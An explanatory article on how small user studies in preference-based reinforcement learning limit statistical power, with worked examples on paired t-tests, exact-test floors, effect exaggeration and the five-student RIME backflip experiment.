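# Statistical power of small user studies in preference-based reinforcement learning

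## How preference-based methods are tested on people

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot, from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does at each moment, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. That formula is hard to write for most tasks outside games, so PbRL replaces it with a function learned from human choices. Two research groups introduced the idea independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The better-known term "reinforcement learning from human feedback", familiar from chatbot training, came later and now usually covers other kinds of feedback too.

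Researchers who develop a new PbRL method generally want to show that it beats an older one, and some test this with participants, often a dozen or fewer. Whether so few participants are enough depends on the study's statistical power, which is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. By convention, a result is significant if two equally good methods would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the difference, and falls as the results vary more.

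### The training loop

Training starts with the agent acting roughly at random while a program records it. The program cuts the recording into short clips, called segments, and shows a person two of them. In the experiments in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), a segment lasted 50 time steps, or about two seconds of video. The person picks the better clip or marks the two as equal. The program uses a batch of these answers to fit a reward model, a function that predicts which behaviour people will prefer and supplies the agent's reward. The agent trains on that reward for a while, its behaviour changes, and the program repeats the process with new clips.

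PEBBLE, a 2021 PbRL algorithm that is the usual baseline in these studies, adds two refinements. The agent explores widely before the first question so that the person has varied clips to judge, and the program rescores all of the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

Most methods fit the reward model with a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model. Let R(A) be the reward that the model predicts for segment A, added up over all its time steps, and R(B) the same for segment B. The probability that a person prefers B is then

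P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the reward model currently gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 3, the formula gives a probability of 20.1 / (7.4 + 20.1), or 0.73, that a participant will choose B. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the observed answers more probable, and the penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 if the participant chooses B and 1.31 if the participant chooses A. Choosing A also makes the correction to the gap between the two totals larger by a factor of 0.73 / 0.27, or 2.7. A careless answer can therefore move the reward model further than a careful one that confirms what the model already predicts, which matters when there are only a few dozen answers.

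The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding 10 points to every time step of both clips would not change any prediction. The reward models of two participants therefore share no common scale, and a study must compare two agents on an external measure rather than by each agent's score on its own learned reward.

### What a study measures

Researchers usually grade the trained agent with the reward function that comes with a benchmark task, which the learning program never uses. In their simulated experiments, Muslimani and Taylor stopped every 10,000 training steps, froze the agent's behaviour and averaged its score over ten attempts at the task. For tasks such as opening a drawer, they counted successes instead. The final return is the score at the end of training. The area under the learning curve adds up the scores throughout training, so it is larger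 when an agent learns early. If one agent scores 100, 500, 800 and 800 at four checkpoints and another scores 0, 100, 400 and 800, their final returns are equal, but the sums are 2,200 and 1,300.

Scoring agents by the task's built-in reward is convenient, but if a participant has a different idea of good behaviour, an agent that learned faithfully from that person will score badly. Careful instructions reduce this problem. Muslimani and Taylor asked people to train an agent to swing a pole upright, and told them to prefer the clip where the pole had swung higher and to treat rapid spinning as usually worse than hardly moving. Such instructions also make participants' judgments more alike than they would otherwise be.

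The number of labels is another common measure, where a label is one answer to one comparison. Researchers either fix this number and compare the agents' returns, or measure how many labels each method needs to reach a given return. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out that counting labels is unfair when one method asks harder questions than another, and that studies with real people can also measure labelling time. Some studies also ask people to rate their workload. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) timed people and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how challenging the choices were and how frustrating they found the labelling.

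Testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test final return and area under the curve separately, each at the 5% level, and count a significant result on either as a success, that chance is between 5% and 10%. It would be 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, if the two outcomes were independent, but a good learner tends to do well on both.

### What a participant costs

Muslimani and Taylor ran their sessions in person, and each session took 60 to 90 minutes for a single task. Participants signed a consent form, went through the instructions with a researcher, watched examples of good and bad behaviour and practised on the interface before the first real question. A budget of 48 comparisons, each with two two-second clips, comes to only 192 seconds of video, not counting replays. Participants presumably spent much of the remaining time waiting for the agent to train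 between batches of questions. On one of the two tasks, they answered eight questions at a time, and the agent trained for 20,000 steps between batches.

A researcher also cannot collect the answers once and use them for both methods, because the clips come from the agent in training, and each method produces different behaviour and so different questions. A live comparison needs a new set of answers and a new run (one complete training of an agent) for every method that each person tries. If sessions were as long as Muslimani and Taylor's, testing two methods on one task with twenty people would take 40 runs and 20 to 30 hours of sessions. A second task would double both.

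A simulated teacher, a program that answers the comparisons from the task's built-in reward, lets researchers do many runs without participants. Muslimani and Taylor added their method, which pretrains the reward model on cheap, low-quality data, to four existing algorithms and tested them on nine tasks. They ran each combination five times with the addition and five times without it, for a total of 4 × 9 × 2 × 5 = 360 runs. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues say that many methods have been tested only this way because user studies are costly and difficult. They also suspect that the field has little experience in running studies on people.

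### How many studies use people, and how many people

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half (22) tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Nine of those 22 (41%), or one in five of all the studies surveyed, included non-experts. None of the 22 described its participants' backgrounds in enough detail.

According to their appendix, they found studies by searching Google for three phrases ("preference learning" and the two names of the field) and looking through papers that cite either PEBBLE or an influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They included conference, journal and workshop papers, but excluded papers that existed only as preprints, purely theoretical work and anything on large language models. This is a reasonable way to get a picture of the field, but it is not a systematic review. The studies cover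 agents that control simulated bodies and robots, not chatbots, whose developers probably hire far more labellers.

"Fewer than half" is also borderline, because the list includes one paper, by Metcalf and colleagues (2023), twice, once with 40 outside participants and once with none. Counting it once leaves 44 papers, and if the entry with participants is correct, 22 of them, exactly half, had outside participants. Even so, many of the papers had none, including PEBBLE and three later algorithms built on it (RUNE, SURF and MRN).

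The appendix gives the number of participants for 18 of the 22 studies that had any: 4, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 15, 18, 20, 20, 22, 32, 40, 50, 50, 70 and 143. The median is 19. A third of these studies used ten people or fewer, and another third used more than 30. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues had a similar impression from their own reading, that studies generally use fewer than 20 labellers.

A study's total number of participants can overstate its statistical power, because power depends on the number of people in each comparison, and a study may divide its participants among tasks or methods. Muslimani and Taylor's user study had 16 participants, but only 7 did one task and 12 did the other.

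These numbers look less unusual next to those from neighbouring fields. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of replicability in human-robot interaction research, gathers sample sizes from several meta-analyses, each covering one topic. For human-computer interaction, Caine's *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* examines every paper from CHI 2014, a leading conference in that field. The PbRL row below gives the median calculated above.

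| Research area | Studies | Participants per study |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | 18 | median 19 |
| Uncanny valley (unease at humanlike robots) | 49 | median 21 |
| Design features of robots at work | 81 | median 22 |
| Children's trust in robots | 20 | median 29 |
| Personal space around robots | 27 | median 37 |
| Cognitive training with robots | 53 | about 75% below 20 |
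| Human-computer interaction (CHI 2014) | all papers | most common size 12, range 1 to 916,000 |

PbRL studies that recruit people are therefore near the low end of the normal range. *Crisis Ahead?* judges the samples in human-robot interaction too small to detect small to moderate effects reliably, and finds that most effects in that field are about that size. This judgement does not necessarily apply to PbRL. Much human-robot interaction research measures attitudes such as trust, where differences tend to be modest, while a better training algorithm might turn an agent that fails into one that succeeds, and a handful of people can be enough to show a difference that large. A researcher has to make some assumption about the size of the differences in PbRL before choosing a sample size.

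Few researchers report a power analysis, the calculation that links sample size to the smallest difference a study can be expected to find. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) examined two human-robot interaction conferences, from 2019 and 2020, and found 68 papers that reported experiments on people. Five of them (7%) reported a power analysis, and only three had done it beforehand, when it could still affect the number of people recruited. Those three papers covered five studies, four of which recruited more people than the calculation called for. One of the four, for example, recruited 47 people when it needed 32. The fifth study had 49 participants, and its required number was reported only as below 250. These studies are weak evidence that planning leads to adequate samples, since researchers who fall short have a reason to leave the calculation out. Part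 of the difficulty may be practical. *PowerMeter* (2026) describes choosing a sample size as a persistent problem in human-computer interaction research, and the existing software as often hard to use.

### Studies with thirty or more participants

Larger preference-learning studies do exist, and most reach their size by not training an agent during the session. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can be nudged into judging clips the way a formula such as Bradley-Terry assumes. One experiment had 124 people in three conditions (39, 43 and 42), and each person compared between 35 and 50 pairs of routes on a grid map. The researchers pooled the answers within each condition and fitted reward models afterwards. Their main test compared individual answers across conditions, so it counted each answer, rather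 than each person, as an independent observation. Answers from one person resemble each other more than answers from different people, and a test that ignores this will overstate the evidence. A second experiment had ten people per condition.

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, had 25 people design signals for a small household robot and used their choices to learn which features of a signal matter. They then had 42 new people rank ready-made signals. Because the rankings were recorded, the researchers could test seven methods on the same person's answers with no extra work for the participant. This is a paired design, in which each participant provides data for every method being compared. Each person ranked only one kind of signal (visual, auditory or movement), which leaves about 14 people per kind if the split was even.

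Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online to judge imaginary mushrooms, with 12 people for each of three ways of asking for their preferences. The error bars on the learning results show variation across five training runs, not across people, so they do not measure how much the results would change with another 12 participants. The workload ratings do compare people. Participants who judged every feature of a mushroom took longer than those who only chose between two mushrooms. Those who also described in words what mattered to them did not report significantly more frustration, but with only 12 people per group, this is weak evidence that the extra work does not add frustration.

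### People, runs and tasks

Results in such studies vary for three reasons, and a sample that is large in one respect can be tiny in another.

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note that human teachers differ in fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding of the task and a habit of picking the quick answer. Teachers also differ in expertise, from crowd workers who have never labelled anything to the designers of the task. The same paper cites a study of language tasks in which hired workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of judgements in one task and 46% in another, while the researchers agreed among themselves on 60% of a small subset. People probably disagree less about clips of a swinging pole. Even so, someone who already knows the task, the simulator or the method may train a very different agent from a novice, and many papers do not report who their participants were.

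Two training runs with the same simulated teacher can produce agents that perform very differently, because each run has its own random seed, a number that fixes the initial settings of the agent's networks and its early exploration. Researchers therefore repeat simulated experiments, typically about five times. In a live user study, each participant usually trains one agent per method, so a low score may come from a poor teacher or an unlucky seed, and researchers cannot tell which from the data.

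A little algebra shows why extra runs cannot stand in for extra people. Say that n participants each train k agents with both methods, and that the researcher averages the difference in return between the methods. Write s for the standard deviation of the true benefit from one person to the next, and u for the standard deviation that the seed adds to each run. The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is

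√((s² + 2u²/k) / n)

If s and u are both 100 points, for illustration, ten people with one run per method give an error of √(30,000 / 10), or about 55 points. One person with ten runs per method needs the same 20 runs of computing but gives an error of √(12,000), or about 110 points. More seeds would shrink the second term, but with one participant the error cannot fall below 100 points, because one person's data can't be used to estimate how the next person would differ.

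Finally, tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. In the simulated experiments of Muslimani and Taylor, adding their method helped significantly in 23 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task and made no significant difference in the other 13. Some of those 13 may be real benefits that five runs were too few to detect, so the count reflects noise as well as differences between tasks. But a task can also be too easy to show a difference between two methods. Muslimani and Taylor began their user study with a pendulum, found it very simple and added a harder task, a pole on a moving cart. Each participant takes an hour or more, so most researchers can include only one or two tasks, and the formula above treats the task as fixed. Recruiting more people for the pendulum task would make its estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the cart task.

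## What a sample of five to ten people can detect

Suppose seven people each train two agents to balance a pole, one with an established method and one with a new one, and a researcher compares the agents' final returns. The scores here are fictional.

| Participant | Old method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 570 | +150 |
| 2 | 310 | 400 | +90 |
| 3 | 500 | 520 | +20 |
| 4 | 460 | 420 | −40 |
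| 5 | 280 | 390 | +110 |
| 6 | 390 | 450 | +60 |
| 7 | 440 | 470 | +30 |
| Average | 400 | 460 | +60 |

The new method did better for six of the seven people, by 60 points on average. A paired t-test, the usual analysis for such data, divides the average difference by the amount that such an average typically varies by chance.

To find that amount, we subtract 60 from each difference and square the results. The squares are 8,100, 900, 1,600, 10,000, 2,500, 0 and 900, which add up to 24,000. Dividing by 6 (one less than the number of people) gives 4,000, and the square root of that, 63.2 points, is the standard deviation of the differences. Dividing the standard deviation by √7 gives the standard error of the average, 23.9 points. The t statistic is then 60 / 23.9 = 2.51.

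The p-value is the probability of a t statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good and the test's other assumptions held. With seven people and a t of 2.51, it is 0.046. The result is only just significant, because 0.046 is slightly below the significance level, the cut-off of 0.05 that the researcher chose beforehand. For seven people, that cut-off corresponds to a t of 2.447.

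The "other assumptions" matter as much as the hypothesis that the methods are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value tests all of them together, including the assumption that nobody chose the analysis because of the p-value it produced. A p-value of 0.046 also does not mean there is a 4.6% chance that the methods are equal, since the calculation starts by assuming that they are. This mistake is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found widespread misreadings in every group.

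A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It extends 2.447 standard errors on either side of the average, which gives 60 ± 58.5, or 1.5 to 118.5 points. These are the true differences that the same test would not reject at the 5% level. If researchers repeated the study many times and the assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference. In this study, the new method's benefit could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

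The standardised effect, d, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which is 60 / 63.2 = 0.95. In a paired study, t equals d multiplied by the square root of the number of people, so a study of seven people needs an observed d of at least 2.447 / √7 = 0.92 for a significant result.

The pairing helped a lot here. If fourteen different people had produced the same fourteen scores, seven with each method, t would be 1.53 and the p-value 0.15. Some people train better agents than others with either method, and taking the difference between each person's two scores removes much of that variation.

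### Power with five, seven, ten and sixteen people

A researcher planning a study does not know the true d, but can estimate how often the study would succeed if d had a certain value. One way is to simulate the study many times, each time drawing seven differences at random from a bell curve whose mean is half its standard deviation and computing t. About 20% of these simulated studies give a t beyond 2.447, so the power for a true d of 0.5 is about 20%. A formula based on the noncentral t distribution gives the same answer without simulation, and the table uses it for paired t-tests at the two-sided 5% level.

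| People | Smallest observed d that is significant | Power if true d is 0.5 | Power if true d is 0.8 | True d needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 14% | 28% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 20% | 43% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 29% | 62% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 46% | 85% | 0.75 |

The second column is also the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, in standard deviations. With five people, the estimate is therefore d ± 1.24. In most studies, that interval includes both no benefit and a very large one.

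These figures match published simulations. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, drew 100,000 samples for each of many combinations of sample size and effect size. With five observations, the t-test was significant 40% of the time when the true effect was 1 standard deviation and 91% of the time when it was 2.

Converting d to a share of people makes it easier to judge whether a d of 1.7 is plausible. If the differences follow a bell curve, the new method gives a better score for 69% of people at a d of 0.5, 79% at 0.8, 90% at 1.3, and 95% at 1.7. So a study with five people is likely to succeed only if the new method would do better for about 19 people out of 20.

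Some algorithms may be that much better, especially if the old method often fails outright. In other fields, effects of this size are rare. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* puts most effective educational and therapeutic interventions at a d of no more than 0.3 or 0.4. The comparison is rough, because those studies mostly divide by the spread between people rather than the spread of within-person differences, and because software can improve faster than teaching. But it is a reason not to assume a d above 1 without evidence.

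Random seeds make a large d harder to reach. In the earlier example, where people and seeds each contributed a standard deviation of 100 points, the differences have a standard deviation of 173 points with one run per method. An average benefit of 100 points then gives a d of 0.58, instead of the 1.0 it would give without seed noise.

Studies that give each method to a different group need even more people. With ten people per group, twenty in all, *How big a sample do I need?* gives a power of 40% to detect a d of 0.8, where d is now measured against the spread of scores within a group.

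### Small samples and false positives

If two methods are equally good, a valid test has a 5% chance of giving a significant result whatever the sample size. If they differ, a smaller study is less likely to detect the difference. Low power is sometimes confused with a high rate of false positives. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, wrongly write in their guide to power for robotics researchers that underpowered studies have a higher chance of reaching significance. De Winter's simulations gave a false-positive rate close to 5% even with two observations, and he concluded that there is no objection in principle to a t-test on samples that small. But with two observations, a one-sample test reached 80% power only when the effect was about 12 standard deviations.

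The 5% false-positive rate depends on the shape of the data. When de Winter drew three observations from a very lopsided distribution, the one-sample test gave false positives 15% of the time, and with fifteen observations the rate was still 14%. Scores in reinforcement learning are often lopsided, because a few runs fail completely. Pairing gives some protection. If the two methods behave identically, a person is as likely to have a difference of +200 as one of −200, so the differences are symmetric even when the scores are not. The differences may not be symmetric if the methods are equal on average but one fails more often.

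### Why five people can never be enough for an exact test

Researchers who do not want to assume that the differences are normally distributed often use a test based on counting, such as the sign test, which uses only the direction of each person's difference. If the methods are equally good, each person is as likely to do better with one as with the other. The chance that five people all do better with the new method is then 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme result in which all five do better with the old method, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The result therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level, however large the five differences are. With six people, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

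The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, but has the same minimum p-value. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks in each direction. Penn State's *The Wilcoxon Tests* derives the p-values by listing every way to attach plus or minus signs to the ranks. For n people there are 2ⁿ ways, all equally likely if the methods are equal, and only two give everyone the same sign. The lowest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ⁿ again. Durham University's *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test* has a dash instead of a cut-off for five people at the 5% level.

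The t-test has no such floor. If five people had differences of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 points, the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.0000001, while the Wilcoxon test would still give 0.0625. The t-test's p-value is so small because the test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and under that assumption five similar numbers are strong evidence that the curve is narrow. Five data points are far too few to check this assumption.

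Even above the floor, different tests can give different results. In the study of seven people, only participant 4 did worse with the new method. For the sign test, at most one person favours the old method in 8 of the 128 possible arrangements, and doubling this gives a p-value of 16/128, or 0.125. For the Wilcoxon test, participant 4's difference of 40 points was the third smallest, so it has rank 3. Five arrangements have a rank total of 3 or less on the losing side, and doubling again gives a p-value of 10/128, or 0.078. The t-test gives 0.046. If a researcher tried all three tests and reported the one that gave a significant result, the real false-positive rate would be above 5%.

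With counting tests, adding people also changes the power unevenly, and can even lower it. Suppose that the new method does better for 90% of people. A sign test on six people is significant only if the new method does better for all six, which happens 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. With seven people, the result must still be unanimous, so the power falls to 48%. With nine, the test allows one exception, and the power rises to 77%. The standard procedure drops anyone who gets the same score with both methods, so one tie among six participants leaves five, which is too few for a significant result.

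A one-sided test, which counts only results in favour of the new method, halves the smallest possible p-value, to 1/32, or 0.031, with five people. Greenland and colleagues defend one-sided tests when the question is one-sided, such as whether a new treatment is at least as good as the old one. But a researcher has to choose the direction before seeing the data, because switching to a one-sided test after getting a two-sided result of 0.0625 doubles the false-positive rate.

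### Significant results exaggerate the benefit

A small study that finds a significant difference will usually overstate it. With seven people, a result is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.92, so if the true d is 0.5, every significant result in favour of the better method will have an observed d at least 1.8 times the true value. The average observed d among those results is about 1.3. Part of the excess comes from samples whose standard deviation happened to be too small. The average difference in points is inflated less than d, by a factor of about 1.9.

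Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use the term exaggeration ratio for the average factor by which significant results overstate an effect. They found that it depends mainly on power. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below 50%, and every row of the table above is below 50% for a d of 0.5. Their example is a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Vote shares move little during a modern American campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. If that guess is right, the study had 6% power, and a significant estimate would be 9.7 times too large on average and have a 24% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

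Errors of direction are a smaller worry in a study that compares training methods, unless the true difference is slight. With seven people and a true d of 0.5, only about 1 in 200 significant results would favour the worse method. With a true d of 0.2, it would be about 1 in 10. (Anyone who tries the first of these cases in the code that Gelman and Carlin published will get slightly different figures, including a power of 16% instead of 20%, because the code uses an approximation to the noncentral t distribution.)

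An exaggerated effect can lead researchers to make the next study too small. A researcher who assumed the d of 0.95 observed in the seven-person study would calculate that ten new participants give roughly a three in four chance of detecting the effect. If the true d is 0.5, the chance is 29%. Gelman and Carlin therefore advise against taking the assumed effect from the study itself or from a single published result. They prefer a range of plausible values from outside evidence, such as earlier studies on similar outcomes. Such evidence may not exist for a new training algorithm, and experiments with simulated teachers are an imperfect substitute because simulated teachers don't make human mistakes.

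There is evidence of this in other user research. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (Groß, 2020) started from a review of 146 studies and analysed 431 statistical tests. Many of the tests had low power, and low-powered studies tended to report inflated effects. Their significant results were also more likely to disappear after a correction for multiple testing. Groß also found signs of publication bias, which means that studies with significant results are more likely to be published. The numbers may differ for PbRL, but the inflation follows mathematically from selecting small studies by significance, so it applies to any field that does this.

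Bartlett and colleagues recommend describing a significant result from an underpowered study more cautiously, by saying that the new method may be better, that the true effect may be smaller than the estimate, and that larger studies should measure it. This is sensible, but readers also need the confidence interval to see how much smaller the effect might be.

### How many significant findings are true

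Low power also lowers the share of significant findings that are true. Suppose 100 research groups each test a new method on seven people. Of the 100 methods, 25 are better than the baseline, with a d of 0.5, and the other 75 are exactly as good as the baseline. With 20% power, about 5 of the 25 better methods give a significant result. So do 5% of the other 75, or 3.75 on average. About 57% of the significant results (5 of 8.75) are therefore true.

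If each study had 80% power instead, 20 of the better methods would give a significant result, and the share of significant results that are true would rise to 20 / 23.75, or 84%. The share is smaller at low power because there are fewer true positives but the same number of false positives.

In general, if a fraction q of the methods tested are really better, then

share of significant findings that are true = (power × q) / (power × q + 0.05 × (1 − q))

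This calculation includes false positives that favour the old method, which make up half of those from a two-sided test. A researcher is unlikely to publish them as a success for the new method. Counting only results that favour the new method leaves about 1.9 false positives and raises the share of true findings to 5 / 6.9, or 73%.

The answer also depends heavily on q, and nobody knows its value for PbRL. Developers often test a method with simulated teachers before recruiting anyone, which should weed out some bad ideas. If half of the methods that reach a user study are really better, the formula gives a share of 80% for studies with seven people and 94% for studies with 80% power. But the formula's 5% false-positive rate is too low if researchers try several outcomes or tests and report the best one. If that raised the rate to 10% without changing the power, the share in the original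 example would fall from 57% to 40%.

Gelman and Carlin more basically question dividing effects into true and false. Real effects vary between populations and settings, and a small one can be positive in one place and negative in another. Two different algorithms are also unlikely to have exactly the same average return. For a reader choosing an algorithm, the size of the benefit is probably more useful to know than whether there is one, and a finding can be "true" in the formula's sense while overstating the benefit severalfold.

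### A non-significant result does not mean the methods are equal

If the seven people had shown an average difference of only 20 points, with the same standard deviation of 63.2, the p-value would be 0.43. This would not show that the two methods performed the same, because the confidence interval would run from −38.5 to 78.5 points, which includes both zero and the 60-point benefit from the original example.

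*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers' own calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference that they considered worthwhile. The researchers were wrong to conclude that the treatments were equally effective, because the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

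Several non-significant results together are not evidence of equality either. If two studies each test seven people and the true d is 0.5, there is a 64% chance that neither finds a significant difference, a 32% chance that exactly one does, and a 4% chance that both do. A reader who sees one success and one failure might attribute the difference to the task or interface, when chance alone can produce it. Combining studies can reveal an effect that none of them shows alone. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five were significant, but the 24 trials together showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

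To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and then rule out anything larger. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) recommends the standard procedure, which is to check whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With seven people, this interval extends 0.73 standard deviations on each side of the average, or 46 points in the example. Even if the observed difference were zero, the researcher could only claim that the methods were within about 46 points of each other, on a task where the old method averaged 400. With five people, the margin would be 0.95 standard deviations. Researchers can almost never show that two methods are about the same with samples this small, though they can sometimes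 show that one is much better.

### Calculating power after the study

When a study finds no significant effect, reviewers sometimes ask for its power. A common answer is to calculate the probability of a significant result assuming the observed effect is the true one. Hoenig and Heisey call this "observed power" and show that, for a given test and sample size, it is determined entirely by the p-value and adds no information. A paired t-test on seven people with a p-value of 0.20 always has an observed power of about 23%, and a p-value of 0.015 always gives about 80%. In most common tests, a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives an observed power close to 50%.

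Low observed power does not explain why a study found no significant difference, because a non-significant result nearly always has low observed power, whether the method is useless or the sample was too small. Treating high observed power as evidence of no difference is worse. If two studies of the same design are both non-significant, the one with higher observed power has the lower p-value, and so provides stronger evidence of a difference.

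A more careful version of the power calculation replaces the observed effect with one that would matter in practice, but keeps the standard error from the data. Hoenig and Heisey show that this can mislead too. In their example, the average is 2 and the standard error is 1.0255, so the result just misses significance and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data do not rule out a true value of 4. But the power to detect a true value of 4 is about 97%, so someone could wrongly take the nonsignificant result as evidence that the true value can't be 4. Once the researcher has the interval, a power calculation adds nothing to the interpretation of the result.

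Some researchers disagree about using observed power for whole literatures. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of published research, accepts the argument against observed power for a single test, but points out that researchers routinely average noisy measurements, so observed power from many studies could give a useful estimate of their typical power. The estimate must allow for the selection of significant results, which have an observed power of roughly 50% or more by construction. Groß avoided this problem by calculating each study's power from its sample size and from small, medium and large effects fixed in advance, instead of using the observed effects.

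Gelman and Carlin's method does the same for a single study, and they think it is most useful when the result is significant. In the seven-person example, a reader who thinks a d of 0.5 is realistic can calculate that the study had 20% power and that its estimate of 60 points is probably too high. A reader with good reason to expect a d of 1.3 would calculate a power of about 80% and have much less reason to discount the estimate.

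## Five labellers: the RIME and residual reward model experiments

A study with five participants can still make a fair comparison if it is well designed. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested a new algorithm with five people and took care that the two methods differed only in the algorithm. The algorithm, also called RIME, is a version of PEBBLE for teachers who make mistakes.

RIME uses the penalty from the Bradley-Terry fit to look for mistaken answers. A high penalty means that the answer contradicts what the reward model has learned so far, so RIME leaves it out of the next fit. The cut-off changes during training. On a simulated walking task it settled at 0.97, which excludes answers that the model gives less than a 38% chance. If the penalty is above 6.9 (a chance below 1 in 1,000), RIME instead reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version. Before the first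 question, RIME also trains the reward model on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the filter has a better starting point than random guesses.

Cheng and colleagues first used simulated teachers that gave wrong answers at five different rates, up to 30%. Averaged over those rates, RIME's return was double PEBBLE's with a four-legged robot (416 against 209), higher with a walking robot (838 against 692), and about the same with a running one (602 against 605).

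### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

For the human experiment, Cheng and colleagues recruited five students from unrelated fields who knew nothing about the robot tasks. Each student taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. The researchers told them only the goal. Each agent learned from 100 answers, in batches of ten.

A session took about 20 minutes, including about five minutes of labelling. Students spent 1.5 seconds on each answer if those five minutes cover the answers for both agents, or 3 seconds if they cover only one agent.

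The researchers present the result as learning curves and write that RIME "significantly outperforms" PEBBLE, but they name no statistical test and give no scores for individual students. They also show a RIME agent doing several backflips in a row.

Nearly 40% of the students' answers conflicted with a reward function that experts had written for the backflip, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. In simulations with 40% wrong answers, RIME failed on the running task, even with ten times as many answers. It failed on the walking task with 45% wrong answers.

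The students' disagreements were probably not random mistakes. If each answer had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, it would carry at most 1 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.029 bits. A hundred such answers would carry at most 2.9 bits, about as much as three perfect answers, which seems too little to teach a backflip. The students may have judged the clear cases correctly and guessed on the close ones, where a wrong answer does little harm. Or they may have had their own consistent idea of a good backflip, in which case some of the "errors" were differences of opinion.

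### Shuffling the clips

For each student, Cheng and colleagues started the RIME and PEBBLE training programs at the same time. When both programs needed answers, the researchers pooled and shuffled the pairs of clips from the two agents. The student compared the clips in each pair without knowing which algorithm had produced them, and the software sent each answer back to the right program.

Hiding the method from the labeller is called blinding, and it prevents expectations from influencing the answers. Five students with no stake in the result probably had few expectations, but blinding matters more when the researchers are the labellers, because they hope a particular method will win. In *S-EPOA* (2024), the authors labelled the clips themselves, with three runs per method and 20 answers per run. The authors also did the labelling in *STAIR* (2025), but in an experiment that asked whether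 two clips showed the same stage of a task, they shuffled the questions to hide which algorithm each came from.

Interleaving the two methods' questions also removes the effect of practice, because both agents get answers from the same student at the same level of practice. If every student had trained PEBBLE first and RIME second, RIME would have had a more experienced teacher, or perhaps a more tired one. The usual remedy is to have half of the participants start with each method, but five people can't be split evenly. Suppose that whichever method comes second gains 50 points. If three people start with the old method and two with the new one, the new method gets an unearned advantage of (3 × 50 − 2 × 50) / 5 = 10 points on average.

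Each student trained both agents, so how careful a student was affected both methods in the same direction. The researchers kept the students' answers separate, which gave the experiment five independent pairs of agents. In *PAWS* (2026), by contrast, ten people each gave 50 answers on each of two robot-arm tasks, for 500 answers per task. One version of the new method was significantly better than all the alternatives on one of the tasks. But if every training run used the same pool of 500 answers, the significance test measures variation between runs, not how much the result would change with ten other people.

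A small drawback of interleaving is that a student who learns what a good flip looks like from one agent may then judge the other agent's clips more accurately. This would probably make the two methods look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain RIME's advantage.

### How much five pairs of agents can show

Even if RIME did better for all five students, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would get a better agent from RIME would run from 48% to 100% (the lower limit is the fifth root of 0.025). A t-test could give a significant result, but only by assuming the data are normally distributed, which five data points can't confirm. That assumption is also doubtful here because an agent may either learn to flip or fail completely, which would split the scores into two clusters.

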